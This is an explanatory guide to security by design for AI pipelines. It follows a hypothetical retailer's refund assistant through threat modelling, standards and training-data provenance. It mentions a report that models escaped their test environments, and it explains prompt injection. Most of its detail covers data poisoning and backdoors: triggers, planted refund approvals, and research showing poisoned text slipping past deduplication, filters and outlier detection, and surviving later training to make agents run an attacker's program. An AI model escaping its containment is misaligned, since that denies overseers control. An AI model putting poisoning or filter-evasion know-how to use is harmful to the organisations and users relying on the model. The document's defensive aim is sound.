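# Security by design for AI pipelines: access control, secure updates, audit trails and anomaly detection

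## What an AI pipeline is and what can go wrong in it

An AI pipeline is the chain of data, code, machines and people that produces, runs and updates an AI model. It starts with data collection and continues for as long as the model is in use, because teams update most models repeatedly. Security by design means choosing the protections for that chain before building it. Many teams instead get a model working first and add protections later.

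Securing an AI pipeline draws on both ordinary computer security and machine learning. Passwords, encryption, logs and backups are decades older than today's models, and several of the older methods need adjusting because nobody wrote out a model's behaviour line by line.

In this hypothetical example, a retailer wants an assistant that answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The retailer starts with a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The model consists of 70 billion weights, which are numbers learned in training, and its developer has published them for anyone to download. The retailer adapts the model with 200,000 of its own customer-service records and expects one million requests a day.

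### From customer records to a running assistant

Data engineers first export old chats and emails from the customer-service system and strip out names and card numbers. Support staff or outside contractors then label each record, marking whether the answer was good and whether a refund was due. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Machine learning principles*, its advice for developers, that whoever creates, processes or labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour. That includes the customers who wrote the original messages.

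Next, the retailer trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a large model's behaviour without altering the original ones. Retraining the whole downloaded model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, would be expensive. The adapter takes up only 200 megabytes. The training program runs a batch of records through the model, measures how far its answers are from the recorded ones, adjusts the adapter's weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash does not erase all progress.

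Staff then test the adapted model on records they kept out of training. If the results are good enough, they load the base model and the adapter onto servers, add a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every customer's message) and connect the order database and the refund system. They later update the system with new records, reworded prompts, patched software and new adapters. The NCSC defines continual learning as any case where data collected in operation affects the model's behaviour, which includes a retailer training next month's adapter on last month's chats.

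Any file that the pipeline makes or uses is an artifact, and each artifact has people who can change it.

| Stage | Main artifacts | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw chats and emails, cleaned records, labels | Customers, support staff, data engineers, labelling contractors |
| Training | Base model, training code, outside software packages, checkpoints, adapter | The base model's developer, package maintainers, machine-learning engineers, administrators of the training machines |
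| Testing | Test questions, pass marks, results | Evaluation staff, anyone else who can write to the test folder |
| Deployment | Released adapter, system prompt, refund permissions, server software | Release engineers, prompt writers, the cloud provider's administrators |
| Update | New records, new adapter, revised prompt, request logs | All of the above, customers included |

Many of the people in the right-hand column do not work for the retailer. An attacker can also exploit artifacts that seem unimportant. For example, someone who can edit the test questions can get a bad model through its tests without changing the model.

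### How a model differs from ordinary software

When a conventional program refunds the wrong order, a programmer can open the code and find the rule responsible. A 200-megabyte adapter contains no readable rules, only about 100 million two-byte numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them that the refund policy has changed.

*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published by the UK's NCSC and its partners, says developers should recognise "that training data defines system behaviour". Editing a dataset is therefore a way of editing the program. If someone changes "refund declined" to "refund approved" in enough records, this can have the same effect as adding a line of code, and a team that reviews only its code will miss it. Datasets also change often for good reasons, and the NCSC points out in its principles that this makes a malicious change hard to tell from a legitimate update.

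Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the model behaves. Sometimes the damage is obvious, as in the NCSC's example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour went wrong after a poisoning attack. A backdoor is harder to catch, because the hidden behaviour appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Suppose the retailer tests its assistant on 5,000 ordinary customer questions, and the trigger is an odd phrase that none of them contains. The poisoned model can then score as well as a clean one, so even a perfect score gives no assurance that the model has no backdoor.

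The base model may carry the same fault. Researchers have altered a language model to give false answers and uploaded it to a public model library, disguised as a clean copy of a popular model. The NCSC cites this case as a reason to care where models come from.

A programmer fixes an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty line and shipping a patch. To fix a poisoned adapter, the retailer may have to find the bad records, remove them and train again, and the result, in the NCSC's words, "is not the same as the old model". Its answers may differ most at the edges of what the old model could do, so removing even fifty records means repeating all the tests. Using an adapter helps, because the retailer can drop it and still have the original 70 billion weights untouched. If the fault lies in those weights, though, the retailer probably cannot retrain them and has to find another model.

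In use, the assistant receives both the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as text, so a customer can attack it by writing a message that reads like an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The NCSC recommends limiting what users can enter and what private data the model can reach, but acknowledges that these measures cannot fully prevent the attack. It is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed, so the refund system's own limits matter more than the wording of the prompt.

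### Basic security terms

Security specialists sort the possible harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber security terminology* (2026) defines each in one line.

Confidentiality is the assurance that data goes only to those authorized to see it. The retailer loses it immediately if someone copies the 200,000 records out of storage. An attacker who repeatedly questions the assistant may also gradually recover pieces of the training records from its answers.

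Availability means that authorised people can use a system when they need it. A flood of junk requests or a deleted adapter would make the system unavailable. At a million requests a day, one hour offline leaves about 42,000 unanswered.

The Australian definition of integrity is the assurance that only authorised individuals have created, amended or deleted data. An intruder who rewrites refund labels violates it. But a customer who fills the support form with planted messages is authorised to use that form, so the data meets the definition even though a model trained on it may go wrong. *An Introduction to Information Security* (Nieles, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2017), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a broader definition of system integrity that works better for AI. A system has integrity when it performs its intended function unimpaired, free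 from unauthorised manipulation.

Several basic tools protect these properties, and each has a gap that another has to fill.

Encryption makes data unreadable without the right key, so a thief who takes an encrypted copy of the customer records but not the key cannot read them. In ordinary training, however, the machine has to decrypt the records to use them, so encrypted storage does not protect them from someone who already controls that machine.

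A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, a fixed-length string computed from an input of any length. Designers of hash functions aim to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. If even one digit in the adapter changes, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. Nieles and colleagues explain that people need an automatic check like this because a reader may not notice that $1,000 has become $10,000, and may not be able to tell which figure was right. A hash alone may not reveal tampering, because an intruder who can replace the adapter can often replace the hash stored next to it.

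A digital signature closes that gap. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature*, a properly implemented signature establishes where the file came from and that it has not changed since it was signed, and it keeps the signer from later denying having signed it. It does not establish that the file is safe to use, so a poisoned adapter signed by the release engineer will still pass the check.

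A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, a key file or a code from a phone. Programs hold credentials as well as people, and the retailer's training job needs one to open the dataset. Weak credentials undermine many other protections. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. Those devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. AI extended the attacker's reach, but the weaknesses were old ones that can also occur in many parts of an AI pipeline.

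Least privilege limits the damage when a credential leaks. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines it as the principle that a system should restrict users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. The retailer's training job can read the cleaned records and write one new adapter, but it cannot delete backups. The assistant can refund an order only if it belongs to the customer it is talking to, and only up to a fixed sum.

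### Where "secure by design" came from

Before the phrase was applied to AI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NCSC and partner agencies in other countries had published secure-by-design principles for software makers in general. The principles asked makers to take ownership of their customers' security, be open about it, and make it a concern of top management. They responded to a complaint that the risk falls on buyers, who usually cannot inspect a product, rather than on makers, who can.

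On 26 November 2023 the two agencies applied the idea to AI in joint guidelines, which 23 domestic and foreign cybersecurity organisations endorsed (CISA, 2023). Outside contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Much of the advice is conventional. Developers should write down the likely threats, check their suppliers, control access, keep logs and prepare for incidents.

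The less conventional advice from the NCSC and its partners addresses the differences described above. They listed prompts, user feedback, logs and test assessments as assets that need protection, along with models and data. They advised developers to compute hashes or signatures for model files and datasets as soon as training ends. Because a change to data, a model or a prompt can change the system's behaviour, they also advised testing major updates as if they were new versions.

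They also placed responsibility on the providers of AI components, arguing that users further down the chain seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. The retailer is both a user and a provider. It depends on a model developer whose training data it has never seen, and its own customers depend on it in the same way.

The agencies admitted that working this way takes significant resources, but argued that it prevents costly redesigns later. That is plausible for a pipeline, where a weakness in the data passes into every model trained on it. But the guidelines do not measure the savings, and they are based on experience with software in general.

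Later guidance has mostly extended the 2023 text. The European standard EN 304 223, published in December 2025, builds on it (techUK, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). Ireland's NCSC-IE (2026) drew mainly on that standard for its advice to public bodies, which adds the end of a system's life as a fifth phase. The main new concern since then has been agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) covers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports voluntary US guidance on securing the environments where developers test frontier models, after a summer in which several companies' models escaped from their test environments.

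### The four jobs of controls

A control is any measure against an attack, and controls do four jobs: they prevent attacks, detect them, record them and help a system recover. US agencies divide the work in a similar way. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they listed ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with AI agents. Their list has no separate heading for recording, though an organisation needs records to report much about an incident.

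A hypothetical attack on the retailer shows how the jobs depend on one another. Suppose the retailer trains a new adapter every Monday. Shortly before the third Monday, someone steals a data engineer's password and plants records that teach the assistant to approve any refund when a certain phrase appears. A second login check would probably have stopped this, but the NCSC warns in its principles that nobody can guarantee complete security.

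Detection comes late because the phrase is rare, so for weeks there is nothing unusual to see. After the ninth Monday, an analyst notices that refunds have climbed but cannot tell from the refund figures when the problem began. Restoring last week's adapter, the eighth, would not remove the backdoor, because that adapter contains it too.

A record of who changed which data, and when, prevents that mistake. With it, the retailer can trace the change to the stolen account and to a date before the third training run. That makes the third to ninth adapters suspect and leaves the second as the last clean one. Recovery then depends on whether the retailer still has the second adapter. If its storage keeps only the four latest versions, the oldest copy is the sixth and no clean adapter remains. Even a stored copy may not work, which is why Nieles and colleagues advise organisations to test their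 backups.

Prevention matters again at the end, because if the stolen password still opens the dataset, the intruder can plant the records a second time. If it also opens the logs and the backups, the intruder can erase the date the analyst needs and delete the second adapter.

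## Deciding what to protect and what counts as done

In the Monday attack, one stolen password opened the dataset and might also have opened the logs and the backups. The retailer cannot block every such route at once, so it needs a way to choose which to block first. Security teams start with a threat model, a written account of what is worth protecting, from whom, and how someone could attack it. The retailer should also decide then what evidence would show that each protection works, because a team can easily settle for weaker evidence once it has spent the money.

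### Assets, data flows and attackers

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. The retailer's inventory starts with the 200,000 customer records, which it must keep secret. Anyone can download the base model's 70 billion weights, so hiding them is pointless, but the retailer must protect its copy from tampering because an altered one would do great damage. The adapter needs protection from tampering too, and it must also be kept secret because its answers may reveal pieces of the records. The inventory also includes the permission to issue refunds, which isn't a file but which a thief can turn into cash faster than any other asset listed. Passwords, test questions, logs and old adapters complete the inventory.

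Next, the retailer traces how data moves and marks the trust boundaries, the places where data or commands pass between parts of the system that the retailer trusts to different degrees. A customer's message arrives from the public internet, where anyone can write anything. The assistant processes the message and may send a payment request to the refund system, so a stranger's text can cause the company to pay out money. A copy of the conversation goes into the request log and from there into later training data, so the message also crosses a second boundary.

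Other boundaries don't involve customers. Software packages and the base model come from outside suppliers to the training machines. The finished adapter then moves from those machines, where engineers experiment freely, to the servers that customers use. At each boundary, the receiving side needs to check for itself what arrives. For example, the refund system should look up who placed an order, because the assistant's request may only repeat what a customer typed.

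The retailer considers three sorts of attacker. A careless insider copies customer records to a laptop to finish a job at home. A criminal group wants money from refunds, ransom or stolen records, and often moves on if the work gets too hard. A state can spend months on one target, but the shop's AI assistant offers it little unless it wants particular people's purchase history. Carelessness often makes crime possible. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including through misconfigured systems and extra, less secure copies.

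### Ranking the threats

The retailer now scores each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for harm, assuming that no controls exist yet, and multiplies the two scores. A 5 for likelihood means several times a year, and a 5 for harm means the threat could cripple the business. All the numbers here are invented.

| Threat | Likelihood × harm | Control | Owner | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
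| A criminal uses a stolen staff password to reach the dataset | 4 × 5 = 20 | Second login check; short-lived credentials | Head of IT | A tester who has a real password but no second proof cannot log in |
| A careless employee copies customer records to a laptop | 4 × 4 = 16 | Staff can view records but not download them | Data engineering lead | A trial download fails and raises an alert |
| A customer's message tricks the assistant into a refund | 5 × 3 = 15 | The refund system checks who placed the order and caps the sum | Payments manager | Test requests above the cap, or for someone else's order, all fail |
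| A criminal plants training records that create a backdoor | 3 × 4 = 12 | A second person approves every dataset change | Machine-learning lead | Harmless marked records that a tester slips in never reach training |
| An outside software package carries malicious code | 2 × 5 = 10 | Training machines install only approved versions | Platform lead | An unapproved package fails to install |
| An intruder deletes logs and old adapters | 2 × 4 = 8 | Copies under a separate account that no pipeline login can delete | Infrastructure lead | A trial deletion fails; a restored adapter repeats its old test scores |
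| Junk requests put the assistant out of action | 3 × 2 = 6 | Limits on requests per customer | Operations manager | Ordinary customers still get answers during a simulated flood |
| A state alters the base model before the retailer downloads it | 1 × 5 = 5 | Compare the file's hash with the developer's signed value; repeat the tests | Machine-learning lead | A deliberately altered copy fails the check |

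Some rough arithmetic explains the score for tricked refunds. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attempt to trick the assistant, and one attempt in ten succeeds. At a million requests a day, that makes one bad refund a day. If each costs €1,000, the retailer loses €365,000 a year. Capping each refund at €50 would cut the loss to about €18,000.

Multiplying scores can mislead, however. The altered base model comes last because it is unlikely, even though the retailer probably could not repair it. A sensible extra rule is to give every threat with a harm score of 5 a control, however unlikely. The check listed as evidence in the last row would also pass a model that someone altered before the developer signed it.

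Each row names one owner, but the owner should not be the only person who judges the result. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code for general-purpose AI separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The retailer can divide responsibility the same way, even though it is not a model developer covered by the code. The payments manager owns the refund cap, the security team supports and monitors, an internal auditor runs the test, and the board sees the result.

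ETSI requires developers and operators to revisit their list of threats whenever they add or update a setting. It also recommends covering three attacks specific to AI, but the retailer's table includes only data poisoning. It omits model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive training information from a model's answers, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The retailer has removed names and card numbers, so it may score both low, but it should write down that reasoning or add both attacks to the table.

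### Matching defences to attackers

Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker, because defenses that stop a teenager may not stop a spy agency. RAND defines five security levels for model weights by the attacker each is meant to stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
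| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making completely untargeted attempts | Second login check, least privilege, access logs, backups |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights only on servers, logging of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
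| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers |

RAND built the levels by interviewing 32 experts from government, security companies, AI companies and elsewhere. The experts estimated on a five-point scale how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each class of attacker, assuming an average technology company as the victim. RAND then generally placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attack became feasible. The scores are rough averages of opinion, not measured success rates. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought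 no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The independent layers account for much of the difference between the upper levels. If each layer stopped nine attempts in ten and the layers failed independently, two layers would let through one attempt in 100 and four would let through one in 10,000. Real layers often share software or administrators, so the gain is smaller. Strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another. In RAND's example, the weights of a well-guarded system can still be stolen because a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

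For the retailer, the base model needs no security level, because RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of weights that anyone can download. The adapter and records are private, and the threat from ordinary criminals would justify SL2. But SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The retailer could complete SL2 and then add the SL3 measures aimed at insiders, such as giving fewer people access and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. It should also record that it accepts the remaining risk from a determined nation-state.

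One of RAND's assumptions does not fit the retailer. RAND had frontier models in mind, whose weights fill terabytes, and their size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. If a storage system lets out only one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte would take more than 11 days and copying the 140-gigabyte base model about 39 hours, which gives guards time to catch the theft. Copying the 200-megabyte adapter would take less than three and a half minutes, so the same limit would be almost useless for protecting it.

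RAND's levels also cover only the theft and copying of weights, not data poisoning or most prompt injection. Weight theft is not the main harm in any row of the retailer's table, but the retailer can still use RAND's practice of naming an attacker before choosing a defence.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme by applying five similar levels to the know-how behind AI systems, which is harder to isolate because it also exists in conversations and people's heads. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of detailed requirements for reaching it.

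### What the European standard requires

EN 304 223 covers much more of the pipeline, including data, prompts, updates and disposal. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. A company has to follow a standard like this only if a law or contract requires it or the company itself adopts it.

The standard contains 13 principles in five phases, divided into 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation, which a company can decline and still meet the standard. The table counts a provision as required if any part of it uses "shall".

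| Phase | Principles | Required provisions | Recommended only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4: staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10: communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

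ETSI assigns provisions to developers, system operators and data custodians, and one company can hold several roles. The retailer holds all three, so it has to read nearly all of the provisions. It is a developer because it adapts a model, a system operator because it runs the assistant, and a data custodian because it controls the records.

Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions, but Provision 5.4.2-2 only recommends that they analyse those logs for anomalies, security breaches or unexpected behaviour. In the Monday attack, a retailer could log every planted training record and every bad refund and satisfy the logging requirement without reading any of the entries, so the logs would not help anyone notice the attack sooner.

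Provision 5.4.1-2 keeps the 2023 guidelines' advice to test a major update as a new version, but again only as a recommendation. In the Monday attack, tests of the second adapter could not have caught the poisoning of the third. Elsewhere, ETSI requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment. Engineers could disagree about whether this covers each Monday's adapter or whether a weekly adapter is a minor update to a system that has already passed. The standard does not define "major", so the retailer should decide in advance which updates count. It could treat any new adapter, base model or system prompt as major, but not a spelling correction in the help page.

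Recovery has a similar gap. ETSI requires a recovery plan that operators must test, but it only recommends ensuring that they can restore a known-good state, meaning a saved version that predates the compromise or is free of it. A retailer could test its plan with last week's adapter without ever checking whether it still has an older, clean one.

ETSI may have left these points as recommendations because the standard has to suit small firms too, and analysing logs takes skilled people. For a system that pays out money, the retailer should adopt all three as requirements and attach figures to them so that someone can check whether they are met. For example, one requirement could be that an analyst reviews unusual refunds every working day.

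### American guidance and European law

NIST's guidance is less settled. On 16 December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. It applies NIST's general security risk framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks carried out with AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026.

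At a workshop that January, participants discussed whether the profile could stay stable over time, the need for consistent AI terms, and use cases that would make it easier to apply (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). Three more working sessions followed in April and May. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", and still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The retailer can take ideas from the draft but should expect changes.

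NIST is also developing control overlays for AI systems. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large general catalogue of security controls, and adjusts them for a particular kind of system. Once finished, the overlays should give engineers something closer to a work list than the profile does. Megas and colleagues described them as still in development in the workshop report.

The EU's AI Act is law, but its cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, in Article 15, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

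A refund assistant probably falls outside Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. That could change if the retailer used the same model to rate its support staff, because the annex also covers monitoring and evaluating workers. The amending law confirms that a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15 as far as its official declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

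A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company that retrains every week will therefore need to know when a series of small changes adds up to a significant one.

The base model's developer has separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. The retailer can ask its supplier how it meets these duties, but the supplier's compliance does not secure the retailer's adapter, records or refund system.

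### Paperwork and tests

A common objection to standards is that they reward paperwork, because a company can write a policy and pass an audit while its system stays as weak as before. RAND partly agrees, warning that an overly prescriptive framework may draw an organisation's attention away from its own needs and towards a fixed list. But it also warns that an organisation can follow a flexible framework and remain insecure.

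The refund cap can be documented without being enforced. A written policy that sets the limit at €50 proves only that someone chose that limit. A screenshot of the settings page shows that someone entered the number, but perhaps on the test system rather than the live one. A year of records with no refund above €50 is better evidence, but maybe nobody requested one. If an auditor sends the live system a €500 request and the system rejects it, the retailer has direct evidence that the cap works on that route. The auditor should then test the other routes, because the call centre may use an older connection that has no cap.

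Checklists are still useful. The low-skilled attacker in the GAO's report exploited weak passwords and the lack of a second login check, which almost any security checklist would have covered. RAND's main concern at SL2 is to leave no blind spots, and a checklist is good for that. Some paperwork is itself a security control. ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from, because developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Without that record, a company that hears about a poisoned website cannot tell whether its model was trained on it.

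The objection is therefore strongest against lists that nobody verifies. A separate RAND report drew on expert interviews and case studies of security rules in high-risk sectors, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four elements critical to compliance: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. A standard such as EN 304 223 supplies the requirements, but someone else still has to check the work and act when it fails.

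Testing can also become paperwork if each company picks tests it knows it will pass. ETSI's answer is a companion document, TS 104 216, meant to guide assessors in evaluating and validating AI systems against EN 304 223. When the standard appeared, techUK described the document as still in development. ETSI has done something similar for internet-connected consumer devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* explains that a separate specification gives assessors a method for testing these products against the baseline, and Germany's federal security office credits that specification with making results comparable.

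For AI, a shared assessment method could stop one assessor from accepting a logging policy while another asks to see a planted event appear in the log. It would not by itself close the gaps in EN 304 223. A retailer that never reads its logs can still pass if the assessor tests only what the standard requires.

Even a good test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If a retailer trains a new adapter every Monday, an annual audit examines one of the 52 it produces that year. When ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing assessment, it said that one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing. Without waiting for an assessor, the retailer can run the refund-cap test on every new release and block any release that fails.

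## Checking and tracking training data

A refund-cap test on every release limits how much a bad adapter can refund, but it cannot reveal a backdoor if none of the test questions contain the trigger. The retailer has a better chance of stopping a backdoor before training, when someone can still read the poisoned text.

Checks on the text catch careless attacks and many mistakes, but researchers have repeatedly got well-written poisoned text past them. The retailer therefore also needs provenance, the record of where an artifact came from and what people and programs did to it. Lineage is the part of provenance that links customer records to datasets, and datasets to adapters.

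### From raw records to an approved dataset

When a batch of records arrives, the retailer notes its source, the time of collection, the account that imported it, which worker chose each label and which adapter wrote the assistant's side of each chat. It does this on arrival because nobody can reliably reconstruct these details months later. For public training data, AI News reports that ETSI requires documentation of the web address and the time of acquisition. The time matters for private data too. If the retailer learns that someone stole an account's password on 3 March, it can pull out every batch that account has imported since then.

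The retailer then computes a hash for each record, lists the hashes in a file called a manifest, and also hashes the manifest. An engineer can compare two manifests to see which of the 200,000 records differ. Each later step produces a new version of the dataset, with its own manifest and a note of the program that made it.

The manifest needs a signature too, since an intruder could replace it along with the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends that organisations use authoritative sources where possible and keep a secure, cryptographically signed provenance database, according to the summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025).

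Only a few accounts should be able to add data to the training set. Everyone else submits records to a holding area, and a second person approves the transfer. Customers complicate this because they write much of the data without logging in to the dataset. The retailer can limit their influence by taking no more than, say, 20 records from each customer.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Identical records have identical hashes, so a program can find them easily, and it can find near-copies by measuring how many short word sequences two records share. Repeated text has extra weight in training, and a record that appears in both the training and test sets inflates the test scores. Removing duplicates stops an attacker who pastes one message 300 times, but does little against 300 differently worded messages from a language model. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examined false passages planted in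 a system that looks up documents before answering. A language model had written each passage separately, and hash-based deduplication removed none of them.

Filters then discard records that break fixed rules, such as chats in the wrong language, fragments, leftover card numbers and text with invisible characters. Some teams also have a language model judge each record. These filters work well against crude poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on a dataset whose poisoned records contained the made-up word "BadMagick". A filter based on unusual word frequencies and a language-model judge each caught every poisoned record.

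Ordinary quality filters are designed to remove junk, but they may not catch planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages, then ran the pages through the filters behind an open training dataset. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the pages with their natural comments, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Deduplication made no difference. The paper estimated that planted comments could reach 0.13% of the documents in a web-scale dataset, about twice Wikipedia's share.

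After filtering, the retailer searches for outliers, records that differ markedly from the rest. Staff read the flagged records and a random sample of the others. If 400 of the 200,000 records contain poison, a random sample of 500 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,500 has a 95% chance. But the reviewer has to recognise it, and "refund approved" under a plausible complaint looks normal. The retailer has an advantage over developers who train on web text because its payment system logs refunds independently. A reviewer can use those logs to check whether the company paid a particular refund, and a program can check all 200,000 records the same way.

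Finally, the retailer copies the approved dataset to storage where nobody can overwrite it. The training job accepts only a dataset whose manifest hash matches the approved one. Without these safeguards, someone could submit data that passes every check on Friday, then alter it before Monday's training run.

### How outlier detection works on text

An embedding model turns each email into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that a computer can measure the distance between two emails. Designers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A detector then looks for vectors that lie far from the others.

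If each vector had only two numbers, refund chats might cluster around (0.8, 0.2) and delivery questions around (0.2, 0.8). A record full of random characters might land at (−0.7, −0.5), about 1.6 from the nearer cluster, while most ordinary chats lie within 0.1 of their neighbours. A detector that ranks records by distance would put that record first. Some other methods divide the data with random cuts and flag points that end up alone after a few cuts. Others sort the vectors into groups and treat a small group as suspect.

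The retailer then has to choose a cutoff. If it flags the most unusual 2% of its records, staff have 4,000 to read. Even if those include all 400 poisoned records, nine in ten flags are false alarms.

The method fails at an earlier point when the poison is written as ordinary prose. A planted chat in which a customer politely asks for a refund and gets one might have the vector (0.79, 0.22), in the middle of the refund cluster, because the vector mostly reflects subject and style, and both are normal. The harm comes from a pattern across records that no single record shows, such as a particular phrase always preceding an approval.

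*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether automated screening can find poisoned training data by mixing 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the trained model leak other people's training data. The paper ran three text anomaly detectors, each on the questions, the answers, and both together. Five of these nine settings caught none of the poison. The best caught 39% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of its flags were false alarms. A language-model judge caught 4%.

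Another approach uses a language model to score how unpredictable a text is, on the theory that planted text reads oddly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter with a cutoff that flagged 5% of clean text. It caught 2.8% of one set of poisoned examples and none of two others, and the poisoned text was typically more predictable than the clean text. A filter for unusually predictable text would have worked well on two of the three sets, but a defender would have had to know to look for predictable text.

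Draganov and colleagues made poisoned training data that contained almost nothing to detect. They told one model to admire a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan, and had it give short answers to everyday requests. They deleted every answer that mentioned or seemed to favour the subject, and trained other models on the rest. When they removed a random tenth of the training data, GPT-4.1 Mini still named Reagan in 78% of its answers to questions about its favourites. When they instead filtered the data with each of four vector-based outlier methods, it named him in 64% to 82% of answers, depending on the method.

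That comparison is somewhat unfair to outlier detection because the main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, so there was no normal majority for the poison to differ from. But the word-frequency filter and the language-model judge did not need such a majority, and neither caught more than 6% of the poison, even when Draganov and colleagues gave them detailed information about the attack.

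### A backdoor that survived later training

The retailer can inspect its own 200,000 records, but not the text used to train its base model. Most of that text was used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from far more text than anyone could read. A developer might hope that careful training afterwards would remove the effects of any poisoned text from that stage.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that hope in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each learned from 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poison. They then trained every model on clean data in three further stages, using example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then rewards for completing tasks that a program could check. This produced agents that operate a computer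 by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily occur on that company's computers. The table shows the share of prompts on which the backdoor fired at least once in 32 tries, after all the clean training.

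| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An 8% chance of success on each of the 32 tries would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure, so the trigger did not necessarily work on the largest model most of the time. Counting any success in 32 tries makes sense for an attacker, who needs only one and may get many attempts, but it would exaggerate the risk to a user who meets the trigger once.

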